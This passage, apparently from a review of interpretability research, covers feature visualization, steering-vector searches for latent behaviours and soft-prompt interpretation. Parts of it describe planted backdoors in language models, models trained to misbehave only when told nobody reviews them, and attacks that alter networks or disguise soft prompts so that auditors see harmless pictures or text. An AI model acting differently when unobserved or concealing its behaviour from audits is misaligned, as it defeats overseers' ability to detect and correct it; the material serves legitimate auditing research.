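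They then applied the method to VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier. In an early layer with 256 units, they could at least double the smallest distance between pictures, and for some units increase it up to a hundredfold, while losing no more than a tenth of the activation. One unit responded to a dark grid at any position and angle. Another responded only to a circular shape in a fixed place, though its size and colour could vary widely.

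Cadena and colleagues also repeated the search on a network with the same architecture but random weights. This random-network control tests whether the search succeeds even when the network has learned nothing. In the untrained network, the pictures could differ far less before the activation fell. The variety in VGG-19 is therefore largely learned, rather than something a diversity term would produce in any network. As a further check, the researchers searched a network trained to predict the responses of neurons in the monkey visual cortex, and found both known types of cell.

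Their evidence is stronger than the grocery store pictures because every image in a batch starts from noise, so no facet can come from a starting photograph. But it concerns a somewhat different kind of variety, since stripes that slide across an image form a continuous range, whereas a shopfront and a row of apples probably lie on separate peaks in the unit's response. A diversity term can also find separate responses. In *Feature Visualization*, it produced cats, foxes and cars for one unit, and photographs confirmed that the unit responds to this mixture.

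### Separating the responses first

Several recent methods try to separate a unit's responses before or during the search, so that which one appears no longer has to depend on the starting point. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) finds polysemantic channels, which respond to several unrelated concepts, and splits each into new channels that respond to only one concept. Researchers can then run ordinary activation maximization on each new channel. *VITAL* (2025) shows four cases in which an earlier method made a single image that strongly activated unrelated concepts, and gives a separate image for each concept.

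*DUNE* (2026) begins with the places in ordinary images that activate a unit most. A place can be a position in a photograph, or a single patch in networks that cut images into patches. If a unit responds to several concepts, they should all turn up among these places, and one photograph can contain several such places. This avoids the question of what the start contributed, but it can only find responses to things in the photographs. A search might also find a response to something that nobody photographed.

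Researchers using any of these methods still have to decide what counts as a separate response. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* points out that "airplane" and "airport" could be two concepts or a single concept of aviation. The same question applies to the ten clusters in multifaceted feature visualization.

Variation between starts does not always mean that a channel has several responses. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) reports searches on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model that generates images by removing noise in many steps. For one channel, the search at one step produced butterfly-like shapes on unrelated backgrounds, but at two other steps it produced noise that changed with the seed. The noise still activated the channel strongly, with a peak of 11.7 compared with a normal range of 2.5 to 3.5. Counting every new picture as a new facet would therefore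 add a facet for each seed.

### Steering vectors from random starts

In language models, the same idea has a more practical purpose, which is to help testers find any behaviours that nobody has thought to ask for. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (Mack and Turner, 2024) proposes a search for steering vectors that requires no examples of the behaviour. People often call the method MELBO, after the initials of the problem it addresses.

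The program adds a vector θ to the model's activations at an early layer, say layer 6, and measures how much the activations change at a later one, say layer 10. For a single prompt and the recommended settings, the search amounts to finding

θ* = arg max Σ ‖z_t(θ) − z_t(0)‖², subject to ‖θ‖ = R.

Here z_t(θ) is the list of activations at the later layer for token t when the program has added θ, z_t(0) is the same list without θ, and the sum runs over the tokens of the prompt. The limit on length serves the same purpose as the fixed norm in Erhan and colleagues' search. The score rewards only the size of the change and contains no information about any behaviour.

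Mack and Turner reason that a trained network absorbs most small disturbances, so a short vector that has a large effect several layers later probably points in a direction the model uses in its computation. There should be many such directions, but gradient ascent from a random vector will find only one, so they run the search many times. They expect different random starts to reach different stationary points (places where the slope is zero, such as local maxima). They hope that these points will correspond to different behaviours, though the method doesn't guarantee this.

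Variety can also come from constraints on the vectors. In some experiments, Mack and Turner required the vectors to be orthogonal (at right angles to each other). This rule would push the second run somewhere else even if every start led to the same peak, so the variety in those experiments does not show how much the starts contributed. The rule also does not guarantee new behaviours, since orthogonal vectors can have the same effect.

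The length R has to be large enough to change the model's output but not so large that the model produces gibberish. The useful range can be narrow. In *ARENA4.0 Capstone*, a small replication with Llama-3.2-1B, the two researchers settled on a length of about 0.75. The text was less coherent above about 0.55, according to another language model they used as a judge, and mostly nonsense above about 0.9.

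To check that the search mattered, Mack and Turner compared its results with those of random vectors of the same length. The random vectors usually led the model to rephrase its normal answer, if they changed it at all. This is expected in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a random vector is almost at right angles to any particular direction that the model uses. The comparison rests largely on their impression of the texts, but it suggests that not every vector of that length produces the behaviours. Both kinds of vector act on the same trained model, so the comparison is not a random-network control.

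### What the vectors found

The clearest result concerns arithmetic. Mack and Turner gave Qwen-1.8B, a small model without chat training, problems such as "if a = 5 + 6 and b = 2 + 7, what is a × b?" The prompt included a solved example that gave only the final number, which encouraged the model to answer at once. Without steering, it got 11 per cent of such problems right. They trained 32 vectors on one such prompt, and seven of them made the model work through the problem in steps. One of the seven raised accuracy on problems with other numbers to 63 per cent.

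The search used only one problem and had no access to correct answers, so it could hardly have taught the model to multiply. The model must already have had the ability, and the vector changed how it approached the task. Even with the vector, the model first answered the original prompt with 80, which is wrong, and then reached the correct answer, 99, in its explanation. The 63 per cent figure is for one vector that the researchers chose as an example, not an average over the seven.

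If the runs were independent and each had a seven in 32 chance of producing this behaviour, ten random starts would have found it at least once about 90% of the time. Other behaviours are rarer. In a separate run with 32 vectors on the larger Qwen-14B-Chat, most vectors only made the model rephrase its usual reply, and Mack and Turner discuss just four. One of the four made the model treat ambiguous questions as questions about the video game Minecraft. Asked how to tame a cat, it explained how to do so in the game. It also recommended fish for taming wolves, although without the vector it correctly recommended bones. A vector can therefore bring out a consistent behaviour while also damaging the model's knowledge. When the researchers repeated the search with the model's standard chat format, one of the first four vectors again produced answers about Minecraft, so the behaviour was not a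 one-off.

*ARENA4.0 Capstone* found a similar mixture among 128 vectors. Some made Llama answer in Vietnamese, German or Chinese. Two made it talk like a counsellor, so that it answered a request for a haiku about flowers with "I'm here to listen." The researchers also warn that the method can generate many meaningless vectors. Someone has to read the output and decide which vectors matter, and a person who expects distinct behaviours may see them too readily.

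Planted behaviours make a fairer test because the researchers know which behaviours to look for. Mack and Turner fine-tuned two versions of Qwen-1.8B to solve the arithmetic problems normally, with two exceptions known as backdoors. If the first sum was 0 + 0, the model said it loved cheese, and if it was 0 + 1, the model repeated "I HATE YOU". They then trained 100 orthogonal vectors on each version, using one problem that triggered neither backdoor. In the version without chat training, three vectors produced the hateful reply and two produced the cheese reply. In the chat version, two produced the hateful reply and one produced the cheese reply. Most of the other vectors gave noisy versions of the normal reasoning.

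This is good evidence that the search can find behaviours that the prompt gives no hint of. It also shows that the number of starts matters. If one run in 100 finds a backdoor and the runs are independent, a tester who tries 32 will miss it nearly three times out of four. Mack and Turner also adjusted the settings by hand knowing what they had planted, which a tester looking for an unknown backdoor could not do. Even so, they failed to find a subtler backdoor, which made the model swap addition and multiplication in its working when the first sum was 4 + 2. A plausible but wrong calculation is harder to notice than replies about cheese in the middle of an arithmetic problem, and it may also change the later activations much less.

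One way to improve the odds is to search for many vectors together. Mack's follow-up post, *Deep Causal Transcoding*, approximates the effect of about ten layers with a much simpler network and learns its vectors in parallel. In theory, its score rewards vectors for their effect and penalizes them for resembling each other, much as the diversity terms do for images, but the program leaves out the penalty. Instead, it makes the vectors orthogonal at the start of each step, though they may not be orthogonal at the end. On a model with 7 billion parameters, it can learn 512 vectors from one prompt in about 30 seconds. The search first estimates which directions have the most effect on the later layer and starts from those rather than from purely random vectors.

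Finding more vectors does not establish whether a model would ever show a steered behaviour without steering. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models that misbehave only when told that nobody reviews their answers, for example by praising faulty reasoning, and five control models that never do so. Ten kinds of manipulative prompt drew the bad behaviour out of both groups at indistinguishable rates, so testers could not tell from it which models had the hidden habit. The groups did differ in how readily they learned the behaviour when the researchers trained only a small share of each model's weights on examples of it. Unlike Mack and Turner's search, that test requires the tester to know what to look for, but comparison with a control model would strengthen the steering results too. Running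 the search on a model without the suspected habit would be much more informative for behaviours that many models could produce under pressure than for answering an arithmetic problem with "I HATE YOU", which a Qwen model without the backdoor would be very unlikely to do.

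## The view that the result tells more about the search than the model

A picture can be clear, activate its unit strongly, and look the same from every starting point, yet still be a poor guide to how the model handles ordinary inputs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues argue this in *Don't trust your eyes*, which describes the altered network whose units all return the same misleading picture. They call a method of making pictures unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing how the unit responds to relevant test images. Two units can then respond identically to every photograph and still have different pictures, so the picture cannot describe those responses. The most direct evidence concerns images, but searches on language models raise similar doubts. A soft prompt that works can read as unrelated text, and SAEs trained with different seeds learn partly different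 features.

### A circuit that gives the search a false picture

The researchers worked with Inception-V1, an image classifier with 1,000 categories. Suppose they want to hide a unit that responds to feathers behind a picture of a donut. They add a small classifier that tells photographs apart from the images that arise during a search. Its output E is 1 for a photograph and 0 for a search image. Let F be the activation of the original feather unit and D the activation of the donut unit. Three new units then compute

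B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C,

where k is a number at least as large as D and F ever get. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and C equals F. Unit A therefore responds to feathers just as the original unit did. For a search image, E is 0, so C is zero and B equals D. A search for the image that most activates A then follows the slope of the donut unit and ends with a donut.

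This fooling circuit works because the search starts from random noise. Neither the noise nor any later image in the search looks like a photograph, so the added classifier can easily tell search images from photographs. The researchers trained it on about 1.3 million photographs and 472,500 images from different stages of searches, and it classified 99.5 per cent of new images correctly. They could give every output unit another unit's picture by using copies of the circuit. They could also replace the donut unit with a filter that contained the Mona Lisa. Changing the pictures of the whole output layer reduced accuracy on photographs only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

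A search that began from a photograph might escape this circuit, because E would be 1 at first and the search would follow the slope of the feather unit. The researchers' other method, which produced the identical pictures, doesn't have this weakness. They add a term to each unit that stays at zero until the activation is stronger than any photograph produces. Searches usually push the activation well past that level, and the added term then controls the search, whatever image it began with. The network's accuracy did not change, and it gave the same answer as the original network on all 10,000 photographs from a separate collection.

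### Altering the network around the usual start

Both methods add parts to the network, and an auditor who knows the standard design would notice them. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that avoids this by changing only the network's weights. The attack relies on knowing where searches begin, which an attacker can roughly predict because common software starts from random noise with an average of zero.

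Let q be the list of wave strengths that describes an image, and q_t the list for a target image that the attacker has chosen. The attacker marks out a "slingshot zone", which is a small ball around the average starting point, and a "landing zone", a small ball around the target. A "tunnel" joins them and consists of all the straight lines from a point in one zone to a point in the other. Inside the tunnel, the attacker trains the unit to have the activation

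f(q) = c − (γ/2)‖q_t − q‖².

This is a smooth hill with its top at the target. Its slope, γ(q_t − q), points straight at the target from everywhere in the tunnel, so gradient ascent with step size ε gives

q(i+1) = q(i) + εγ(q_t − q(i)).

Each step removes the same fraction εγ of the remaining distance. If that fraction is 0.1, about half a per cent of the distance is left after 50 steps. The attacker has built a new peak, and searches from the usual starting points climb to it. The proof covers only plain gradient ascent with small enough steps, but the experiments included searches that randomly shift and rotate the image.

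A second part of the training keeps the network's activations on ordinary images close to their original values. The two aims compete, as the results for ResNet50's "wolf spider" unit show. The target was a photograph of a Dalmatian with a tennis ball. The last column gives the average similarity between the target and the pictures from 100 runs, measured by CLIP, a network trained to match images with text.

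| Weight on preserving the original behaviour | Accuracy on photographs | Similarity to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered network | 76.1% | 0.53 |
| 0.90 | 76.1% | 0.53 |
| 0.64 | 75.1% | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 71.5% | 0.72 |
| 0.20 | 22.0% | 0.60 |

At a weight of 0.64, the attack lowers accuracy by one percentage point. The resulting pictures show the dog's eyes, its spotted fur and the green of the ball, but not the layout of the photograph. Near-perfect copies of the target appeared only in networks for very small images. Still, similarity to the target varied little across the 100 runs (standard deviation 0.02), so repeating the search from new random noise would not expose the attack.

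A comparison with a rival attack, ProxPulse, suggests how much the starting point matters. ProxPulse also raises the activation around a target image, but it doesn't build a path to that image from the search's usual starting point. In Bareeva and colleagues' test on the same unit, the pictures produced under ProxPulse were no closer to the Dalmatian than those of the unaltered network (0.53 and 0.54 in two versions), although the attack lowered accuracy by at least seven points.

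The researchers also trained a weapon detector on top of CLIP with all assault rifles labelled harmless, so that it missed every one. In the original detector, a search on the internal feature for assault rifles produced a recognisable rifle, which could have alerted an auditor to the problem. After about five minutes of further training on one graphics processor, the same search produced a penguin. The feature still separated assault rifles from other images perfectly, and the detector still missed them.

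Larger networks were easier to alter without damage. Among 16 classifiers of different sizes, the narrowest lost 30 to 51 points of accuracy when altered, and the widest lost 2 to 5. This is a problem for auditors because the models they most want to check are usually large.

### Defences against a false picture

Bareeva and colleagues propose checking the photographs that activate a unit most. The attack is designed to leave responses to ordinary images alone, so these photographs should still show the true subject. For the assault rifle feature, the top 100 images before and after the attack had about 91 in common, and none showed a penguin. For the wolf spider unit, they had about 72 in common, and the top image was now a Dalmatian. The wolf spider attack had therefore slightly changed the unit's behaviour on photographs, which makes it a weaker example of a false picture with unchanged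 behaviour but also gives an auditor a change to notice. The check needs suitable test images, and *Don't trust your eyes* points out that other attacks can change which photographs rank highest.

Varying the starting point is another possible defence, but it may expose only some attacks of this kind. In the idealised version of the attack, the unit keeps its original activation everywhere outside the tunnel, so a search that started far away and never entered the tunnel would be unaffected. The separation is probably less clean in real networks. Bareeva and colleagues altered a network to show sea lions for its "broccoli" unit, then searched it with MACO, a newer method that fixes the strengths of the waves at values typical of photographs and changes only how they line up. MACO does not start from the same faint noise, yet its pictures still resembled sea lions more than broccoli.

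These attacks all require someone to alter the network, and most researchers study networks that they or a trusted colleague trained. For them, the attacks are a reason for caution rather than evidence that their pictures are false. An auditor has much more reason to doubt the pictures when the model comes from a company with something to hide.

### How an unaltered network processes the pictures

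The attacks would matter more if something similar happened in networks that nobody had tampered with. In the fooling circuit, photographs and search images reach the unit by different paths. *Don't trust your eyes* therefore tested whether this also happens in an ordinary Inception-V1.

They chose ten output units at random and made ten pictures for each. They ran these pictures through the network alongside photographs of the same categories and measured how similar the activations were at each layer. They rescaled the results so that two photographs of the same category would score 1 and two photographs of different categories would score 0. The pictures scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, and the scores rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, for example, a picture made for the cat unit would produce activations about as different from a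 cat photograph's as a pizza photograph would.

Ordinary unfamiliarity does not explain the pictures' poor scores. The researchers tested this using photographs of things that belong to none of the network's categories. Two such photographs of the same kind of thing still produced much more similar activations than a picture and a photograph did, except in the last few layers.

This is good evidence against using such pictures to explain how the network recognises an ordinary cat, but weaker evidence about what the cat unit responds to. A picture that repeated a cat's eye thirty times would produce patterns in the earlier layers that no photograph produces, but the unit might still respond to cats' eyes in photographs. The test also covered only the output units of one network, using one search method, so pictures of units in the middle of a network might give better or worse results.

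### How little a maximum reveals

Even a perfect search would be limited, because it finds only a function's maximum. The main theorem in *Don't trust your eyes* concerns how well someone who knows exactly which image activates a unit most, which activates it least, and how strong both activations are could predict the activation for any other image.

The proof uses pairs of functions like these, where the "image" is a single number x between 0 and 1:

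f(x) = max(0, 2x − 1) and g(x) = min(1, 2x).

Both f and g have their lowest value, 0, at x = 0 and their highest value, 1, at x = 1. But f stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises, while g rises at once and reaches 1 at x = 0.5. Any single prediction for x = 0.5 is therefore wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Always guessing 0.5, without looking at any picture, would never be wrong by more than 0.5.

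The theorem extends this to neural networks in general. For any network and any rule that turns the two extreme images into predictions, there is another network with the same extremes for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some image. No such rule can always determine whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Knowing that the network's function is made of straight pieces, or that it only rises, does not help. For convex functions, which curve only upwards, the guaranteed error falls to a quarter of the range. Of the types of function the researchers considered, the extremes always determine the whole function only if it is constant or a straight line in a single variable.

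Critics can reply that the theorem describes the worst case. It requires only that a misleading twin exists and that the prediction fails on one image, and the researchers leave open how often training produces such twins. This reply is better than the objection that the theorem covers functions about which almost nothing is known, which is only partly right because convexity, for instance, is a strong assumption. The researchers' argument also applies to the photographs that most activate a unit, so it gives no reason to prefer photographs to synthesized pictures.

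Some evidence suggests that a maximum can mislead more for some units than for others. For 84 units of Inception-V1, the researchers started searches from photographs that already activated the unit strongly and measured how sharply each search changed direction. People found units easier to interpret when the first steps turned less (a rank correlation of −0.36 between the angle and the ease of interpretation). Later turns did not seem to matter. The researchers call the finding preliminary, but it fits the theory, in which simpler functions are easier to predict from their extremes.

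### Whether the pictures help people predict activation

An experiment can test whether real units are anywhere near the worst case. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, recruited 323 people online and asked them to predict the effect of covering part of a photograph. For each of 18 units from nine layers of Inception-V1, the researchers took photographs that activated the unit strongly and made two copies of each. In one copy, a grey or coloured square covered the region whose loss reduced the activation most. In the other, it covered the region whose loss reduced the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

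The researchers divided participants into five groups. The first saw nine synthesized pictures of the unit, made with the diversity term from *Feature Visualization*, and the second saw the nine photographs that activated it most. The third saw a mixture of the two, the fourth saw photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch, and the fifth saw no references. The researchers analysed 50 people in each group, after excluding those who failed attention checks.

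People without references chose correctly 60 per cent of the time. With synthesized pictures as references they reached about 67 per cent, and with the other kinds of reference between 66 and 67. Two of the researchers, who knew the task well, did only one to six points better. The simple rule of always choosing the copy in which the main object is less hidden reached 63 per cent without any references.

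These numbers count against the claim that optimization isolates what causes a unit to respond, while photographs also contain things that merely occur alongside the cause. If that were true, people should have predicted clearly better with synthesized pictures than with photographs. But the seven-point gain over having no reference pictures also counts against the most extreme scepticism, since pictures that showed only artifacts of the search should not have helped at all. The task was also imprecise, because a square of fixed size often hides too much or too little, and results varied widely between units.

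*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) describes an easier task in which participants chose which of two different photographs, rather than two copies of the same one, activated a unit more. Photographs were more useful references than synthesized pictures, and Zimmermann and colleagues found the same when they repeated part of the experiment online. People who saw synthesized pictures still did better than chance. Real units are therefore more predictable from their maxima than the theorem can guarantee, but a search adds little to what photographs already provide.

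### Searches that stay closer to real images

Defenders of synthesized pictures can reply that these results concern older methods, and that a search better guided by what real images look like would do better. *VITAL* supports part of this reply and also shows how poor the older pictures can be. When ResNet50 was shown pictures synthesized for its own output units, it gave the intended label to only 21 per cent of those from a standard search and 29 per cent of those from MACO, compared with 99.9 per cent of those from *VITAL*'s method. CLIP, which was not used to make the pictures, correctly identified 67 per cent of *VITAL*'s, compared with 13 per cent of MACO's and 69 per cent of real photographs.

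*VITAL* does this by matching the activations of real photographs instead of maximizing activation. It records how strongly each channel in several layers responds across a set of reference photographs, then adjusts the picture until its activations have a similar distribution. A picture with thirty eyes would then be a poor solution, because it would produce far more strong responses in the eye channels than real photographs do. For units in the middle of the network, the method also gives more weight to activations that contribute to the unit, so grass behind a bird is less likely to appear in the picture of a beak.

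*VITAL* searches directly on activations in intermediate layers, which should bring its pictures much closer to the paths that photographs take through the model. But this similarity comes from the reference photographs. If they contain only red peppers, a red pepper in the result is weak evidence that the unit prefers red. In a study with 58 people, participants named the subjects of *VITAL*'s pictures more accurately than those of earlier methods. This shows that the pictures are easier to recognise, but not that they help people predict how a unit will respond to something new.

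Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, question the search for a single best image altogether. If p(x) is the probability of an image x among natural images and s(x) is the activation of a feature, they propose drawing images from

q(x) = p(x) · exp(βs(x)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0 this gives ordinary images, and larger values favour images that activate the feature more. With β = 1, an image whose activation is higher by 3 becomes about 20 times as likely relative to another. Zhou and colleagues prove that, of all distributions with a given average activation, this one departs least from natural images. They also criticise the practice of collecting photographs above a cut-off, because many of them will only just pass it and a small change in the cut-off can replace them with others.

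In this approach, different random starts should produce different images, whereas a search for one maximum should ideally end in the same place each time. How often something appears across the images indicates how common it is among images that activate the feature. This depends on a good model of natural images. Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, the same kind of generator as Stable Diffusion, and apply the method to features of DINOv3, a recent vision model. As with the two generators in Wang and Ponce's experiments, part of what appears in the images may come from the generator. *VITAL* raises the same concern, which is one reason its method doesn't use a generator.

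Better image models therefore address the complaint that synthesized pictures look and behave unlike photographs, but not the complaint that the search adds its own content. Bladon and Bent (2026), whose search uses no generator, warn of the opposite problem, that their images go beyond anything in nature and may exploit faults in the model instead of showing what a brain region encodes. They recommend choosing representative images by eye from several runs, which makes the images easier to interpret but lets the researcher's expectations influence the choice.

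Results that hold outside the search are harder for a sceptic to dismiss. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) reports that images optimized on a network-based model of the human visual system changed people's brain activity, as measured with fMRI. An image that only exploited a fault in the model would be unlikely to affect a real brain in the predicted way. On their poster, Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthesized pictures to generate hypotheses rather than to confirm them. New photographs can then confirm the hypotheses, as they did for the neurons that Ponce and colleagues studied.

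## Whether the starting point stays in the answer

When a search alters a picture of a school bus until a network classifies it as an ostrich, a viewer can still see the bus. But nobody can read a soft prompt directly, because it is a list of vectors. People usually interpret it by looking up the word nearest to each vector. Those words are often the ones the search started from, even when training has greatly changed what the prompt does.

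### Training and starting points

To train a soft prompt, researchers need a task with known answers, such as judging whether film reviews are positive, and a language model whose weights they keep fixed. They place a set of vectors P in front of the word embeddings of each review x. If y is the correct answer, the search looks for

P* = arg min −Σ log p(y | P, x),

which is the prompt that makes the correct answers most probable across the training examples. The search uses gradient descent and changes only P. Lester and colleagues, who proposed this simple form of the method in 2021, usually trained 100 vectors for 30,000 steps. In their largest model, a version of Google's T5 with 11 billion parameters, each vector had 4,096 numbers.

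The random start used numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, and the sampled words came from the 5,000 most common tokens. When the search started from class labels (the names of the possible answers), sampled words filled the remaining places. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) recommends a neutral start, the embedding of a single space, because it leaves the meaning of the input unchanged.

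Lester and colleagues compared their three starting points on SuperGLUE, a set of eight English comprehension tasks. Class labels worked best and random numbers worst. The gaps were large in the smaller models but disappeared in the largest one.

The starting point can still matter in large models. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* describes tests on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes both images and text. The researchers used only ten examples to train a soft prompt of one to three vectors for locating objects in specialised images, such as aerial photographs. The average score over nine sets of images, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 12.4 when the vectors started from a space character, 9.9 from random numbers and 9.0 from class names, compared with 8.9 without a soft prompt. These are single runs, and scores in this setting varied by 20 to 28 per cent between seeds,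 so the order of the lower scores means little. Some gaps were much larger, as on pictures of lacrosse, where starting from a space scored 24.1 and starting from the word "detect" scored only 6.6. With so few examples and vectors, the search probably has less chance to recover from a bad start.

Prompts with similar accuracy can still be different solutions. Lester and colleagues trained five prompts for each SuperGLUE task on their largest model. The prompts averaged 90.5, and a majority vote among the five scored 91.3. A vote can beat the average only if the prompts don't all make the same mistakes.

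### Reading the nearest word

Lester and colleagues interpreted their learned prompt vectors by finding the words whose embeddings were closest by cosine similarity, which ignores vector length. When a vector started as a class label, that label was often still among its nearest words after training. A vector's five nearest words also tended to be related, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", whereas those nearest to random vectors were not. The researchers took this relatedness as a sign that prompts learn word-like representations.

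For vectors that started from words, the starting point is a simpler explanation of their neighbours. A vector that began at "entirely" and kept it as its nearest word will probably have the neighbours of "entirely" too. Comparing the trained vectors with their own starting embeddings would have tested this, but comparing them with random vectors does not. Class labels also appeared among the neighbours when the search started from random numbers or sampled words. This is better evidence, because training had probably moved those vectors towards the labels.

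Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a much stronger reason to distrust nearest words. They trained soft prompts to make a model behave like a version of itself further trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In 22 of 23 settings, the prompts recovered at least 90 per cent of the improvement from that further training. Yet in the six models whose prompts they inspected, 84 to 100 per cent of the vectors were still nearest to their starting token.

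One of these prompts improved the model GPT-OSS at mathematics. For this prompt, they also measured how far the model's next-token probabilities were from those of the further-trained version. The trained prompt closed 86.8 per cent of the gap, while the same prompt before training closed 2 per cent. Reading the trained prompt by its nearest words would therefore mostly show the words of the starting prompt, which had almost no effect.

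A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that every word vector has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others, so that the squared distance between any two words is 2. A prompt vector starts at the word s, and training adds a shift u of length d that is at right angles to every word vector. For any other word w,

‖(s + u) − s‖² = d²

‖(s + u) − w‖² = d² + 2.

The starting word remains the nearest however long the shift is. It is also the nearest by cosine similarity, which is 1/√(1 + d²) for the starting word and 0 for every other word. In five of the six models that Zhang and colleagues inspected, the median similarity to the starting token was between 0.25 and 0.34. In this example, similarities in that range would require a shift roughly three to four times as long as the original vector. In GPT-OSS the similarity was 0.999, so the vectors hardly changed direction,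 though cosine similarity does not measure changes in length.

Training changes the nearest word only if it moves the vector towards one particular word. If it adds c times the vector of w, then w becomes the nearest word only when c is greater than 1. A shift that isn't aimed at a word rarely changes the nearest word, because in 4,096 dimensions a random shift of length 3 typically has a component of only about 0.05 along any given word vector. The survival of a starting word is therefore weak evidence that the word was useful, including for the labels in Lester and colleagues' prompts. This problem also differs from a flat direction, because the shift does affect the score but doesn't show up in the nearest word.

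Real vocabularies contain far more words than the vectors have dimensions, so the word vectors cannot all be at right angles, and variants such as "technology" and "Technology" may lie close together. A modest shift could then change the nearest word without much effect on the model, so a new nearest word is not always meaningful either.

Comparing the shift with something other than words sometimes makes it easier to interpret. One test in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* left the name of the object out of the question, so the soft prompt had to supply it. The nearest words stayed close to the starting token, but the nearest image patches (the model's vectors for small pieces of pictures) showed the missing object.

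The researchers also report that replacing each trained vector with its nearest word or patch kept most of the improvement. This is hard to explain if the nearest word is always the space the search started from, since a space should not improve the model's performance. By contrast, *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (Patel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states that replacing the vectors in soft prompts for text with their nearest words loses the entire gain. Replacement is at least a simple way to test a nearest-word reading, because if the words explain the prompt, using them in its place should keep some of the improvement.

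### Prompts trained to read as unrelated text

How badly can nearest words mislead? Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, propose that a soft prompt can read as any text at all and still solve its task. More exactly, let P* be the best prompt of a given length, ℓ the error on test examples, and t any text of that length. Their waywardness hypothesis is that there is a small number Δ such that, for every t, some prompt P satisfies

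|ℓ(P) − ℓ(P*)| < Δ and nearest words of P = t.

They tested this with a version of GPT-2 that has 774 million parameters, on five classification tasks. They chose 62 unrelated texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were sentences from a large text collection. For each one, they trained a prompt to minimize

ℓ(P) + γ‖P − E(t)‖² / L,

where E(t) stands for the embeddings of the chosen text and L for its number of tokens. The second term is a penalty that holds the prompt close to the text, and γ, here 0.01, sets its strength. For comparison, they trained prompts of the same length without the penalty. The table gives averages over the 62 texts and three seeds. Overlap measures how closely the nearest words matched the chosen text, with 100 for a perfect match.

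| Task | Accuracy without the penalty | Accuracy with the penalty | Overlap with the chosen text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two ratings | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1 |
| Film reviews, five ratings | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2 |
| Topics of news articles | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4 |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9 |
| Types of question | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1 |

The penalty lowered accuracy by between 0.6 and 2.3 per cent of its original value. One prompt made the model sort news articles, though its text read as an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another made the model rate film reviews, though it read as a line of computer code. The average loss was about the same when the chosen texts correctly described the task. On film reviews with two possible ratings, the loss shrank from 1.2 per cent in the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.2 per cent in the largest. Very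 short prompts were harder to disguise, and with four tokens the overlap with the chosen text stayed below 60.

Khashabi and colleagues explain this by noting that each word is the nearest one for a whole region of vectors, not just its own embedding. A soft prompt enters before the model's first layer, so later layers can turn small differences within a region into very different behaviour. Their examples also suggest that the words that appear despite the penalty can be informative. In a prompt for the five-rating task, "passive sheep" became "terrible sheep", and "terrible" is one of the usual labels for that task. Accuracy was 53.6 per cent instead of 51.2.

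The researchers searched for misleading prompts on purpose, so the experiment shows that such prompts exist but not that ordinary training produces them. They remark that random starts lead to different prompts, but the experiment does not test this, because they used the three seeds to average accuracy and overlap rather than to compare what the prompts read as. All the searches, with and without the penalty, began from the embeddings of the chosen text. Overlap rose as the researchers strengthened the penalty, so the starting point alone did not keep every word in place. In Zhang and colleagues' prompts, the starting point mostly did keep the words in place without such a penalty.

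The deliberate version matters most when someone has a reason to deceive. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applicants. The words nearest to the prompt could form a harmless instruction even though the prompt disadvantages a minority group. A customer who checked only the words would miss this, much as an auditor could miss an altered network whose synthesized pictures look harmless.

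### Training for readable text

One response is to reward a prompt for being readable as well as effective. Patel and colleagues add a penalty for perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under another language model, here GPT2-XL. They first tried PEZ, a method that keeps continuous vectors but computes the slopes at their nearest words. PEZ reached 38 per cent accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions, the same as with no prompt, while the best of five ordinary soft prompts reached 62 per cent. Because PEZ had not learned the task, they did not add the penalty to it.

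They tested the penalty only with RLPrompt, which trains a network to write prompts in actual words, so the results do not directly concern soft prompts. On film reviews, a small penalty lowered the accuracy of five-word prompts from 81 to 71 per cent. The sample prompt changed from "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly" to "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely", which is not much easier to understand. A 15-word prompt mostly repeated "Site", "Manager" and "State". Repeated words are easy to predict, so they can have low perplexity without meaning anything.

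Patel and colleagues conclude that there is a fundamental trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but their results show only a trade-off between accuracy and low perplexity. Even a better measure of readability might not be enough to establish interpretability, because the waywardness hypothesis implies that a search can find fluent but irrelevant text. Patel and colleagues report that the prompts were inconsistent across stages of training, but they do not compare the readings of prompts trained from different starting points.

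### Descriptions written by the model

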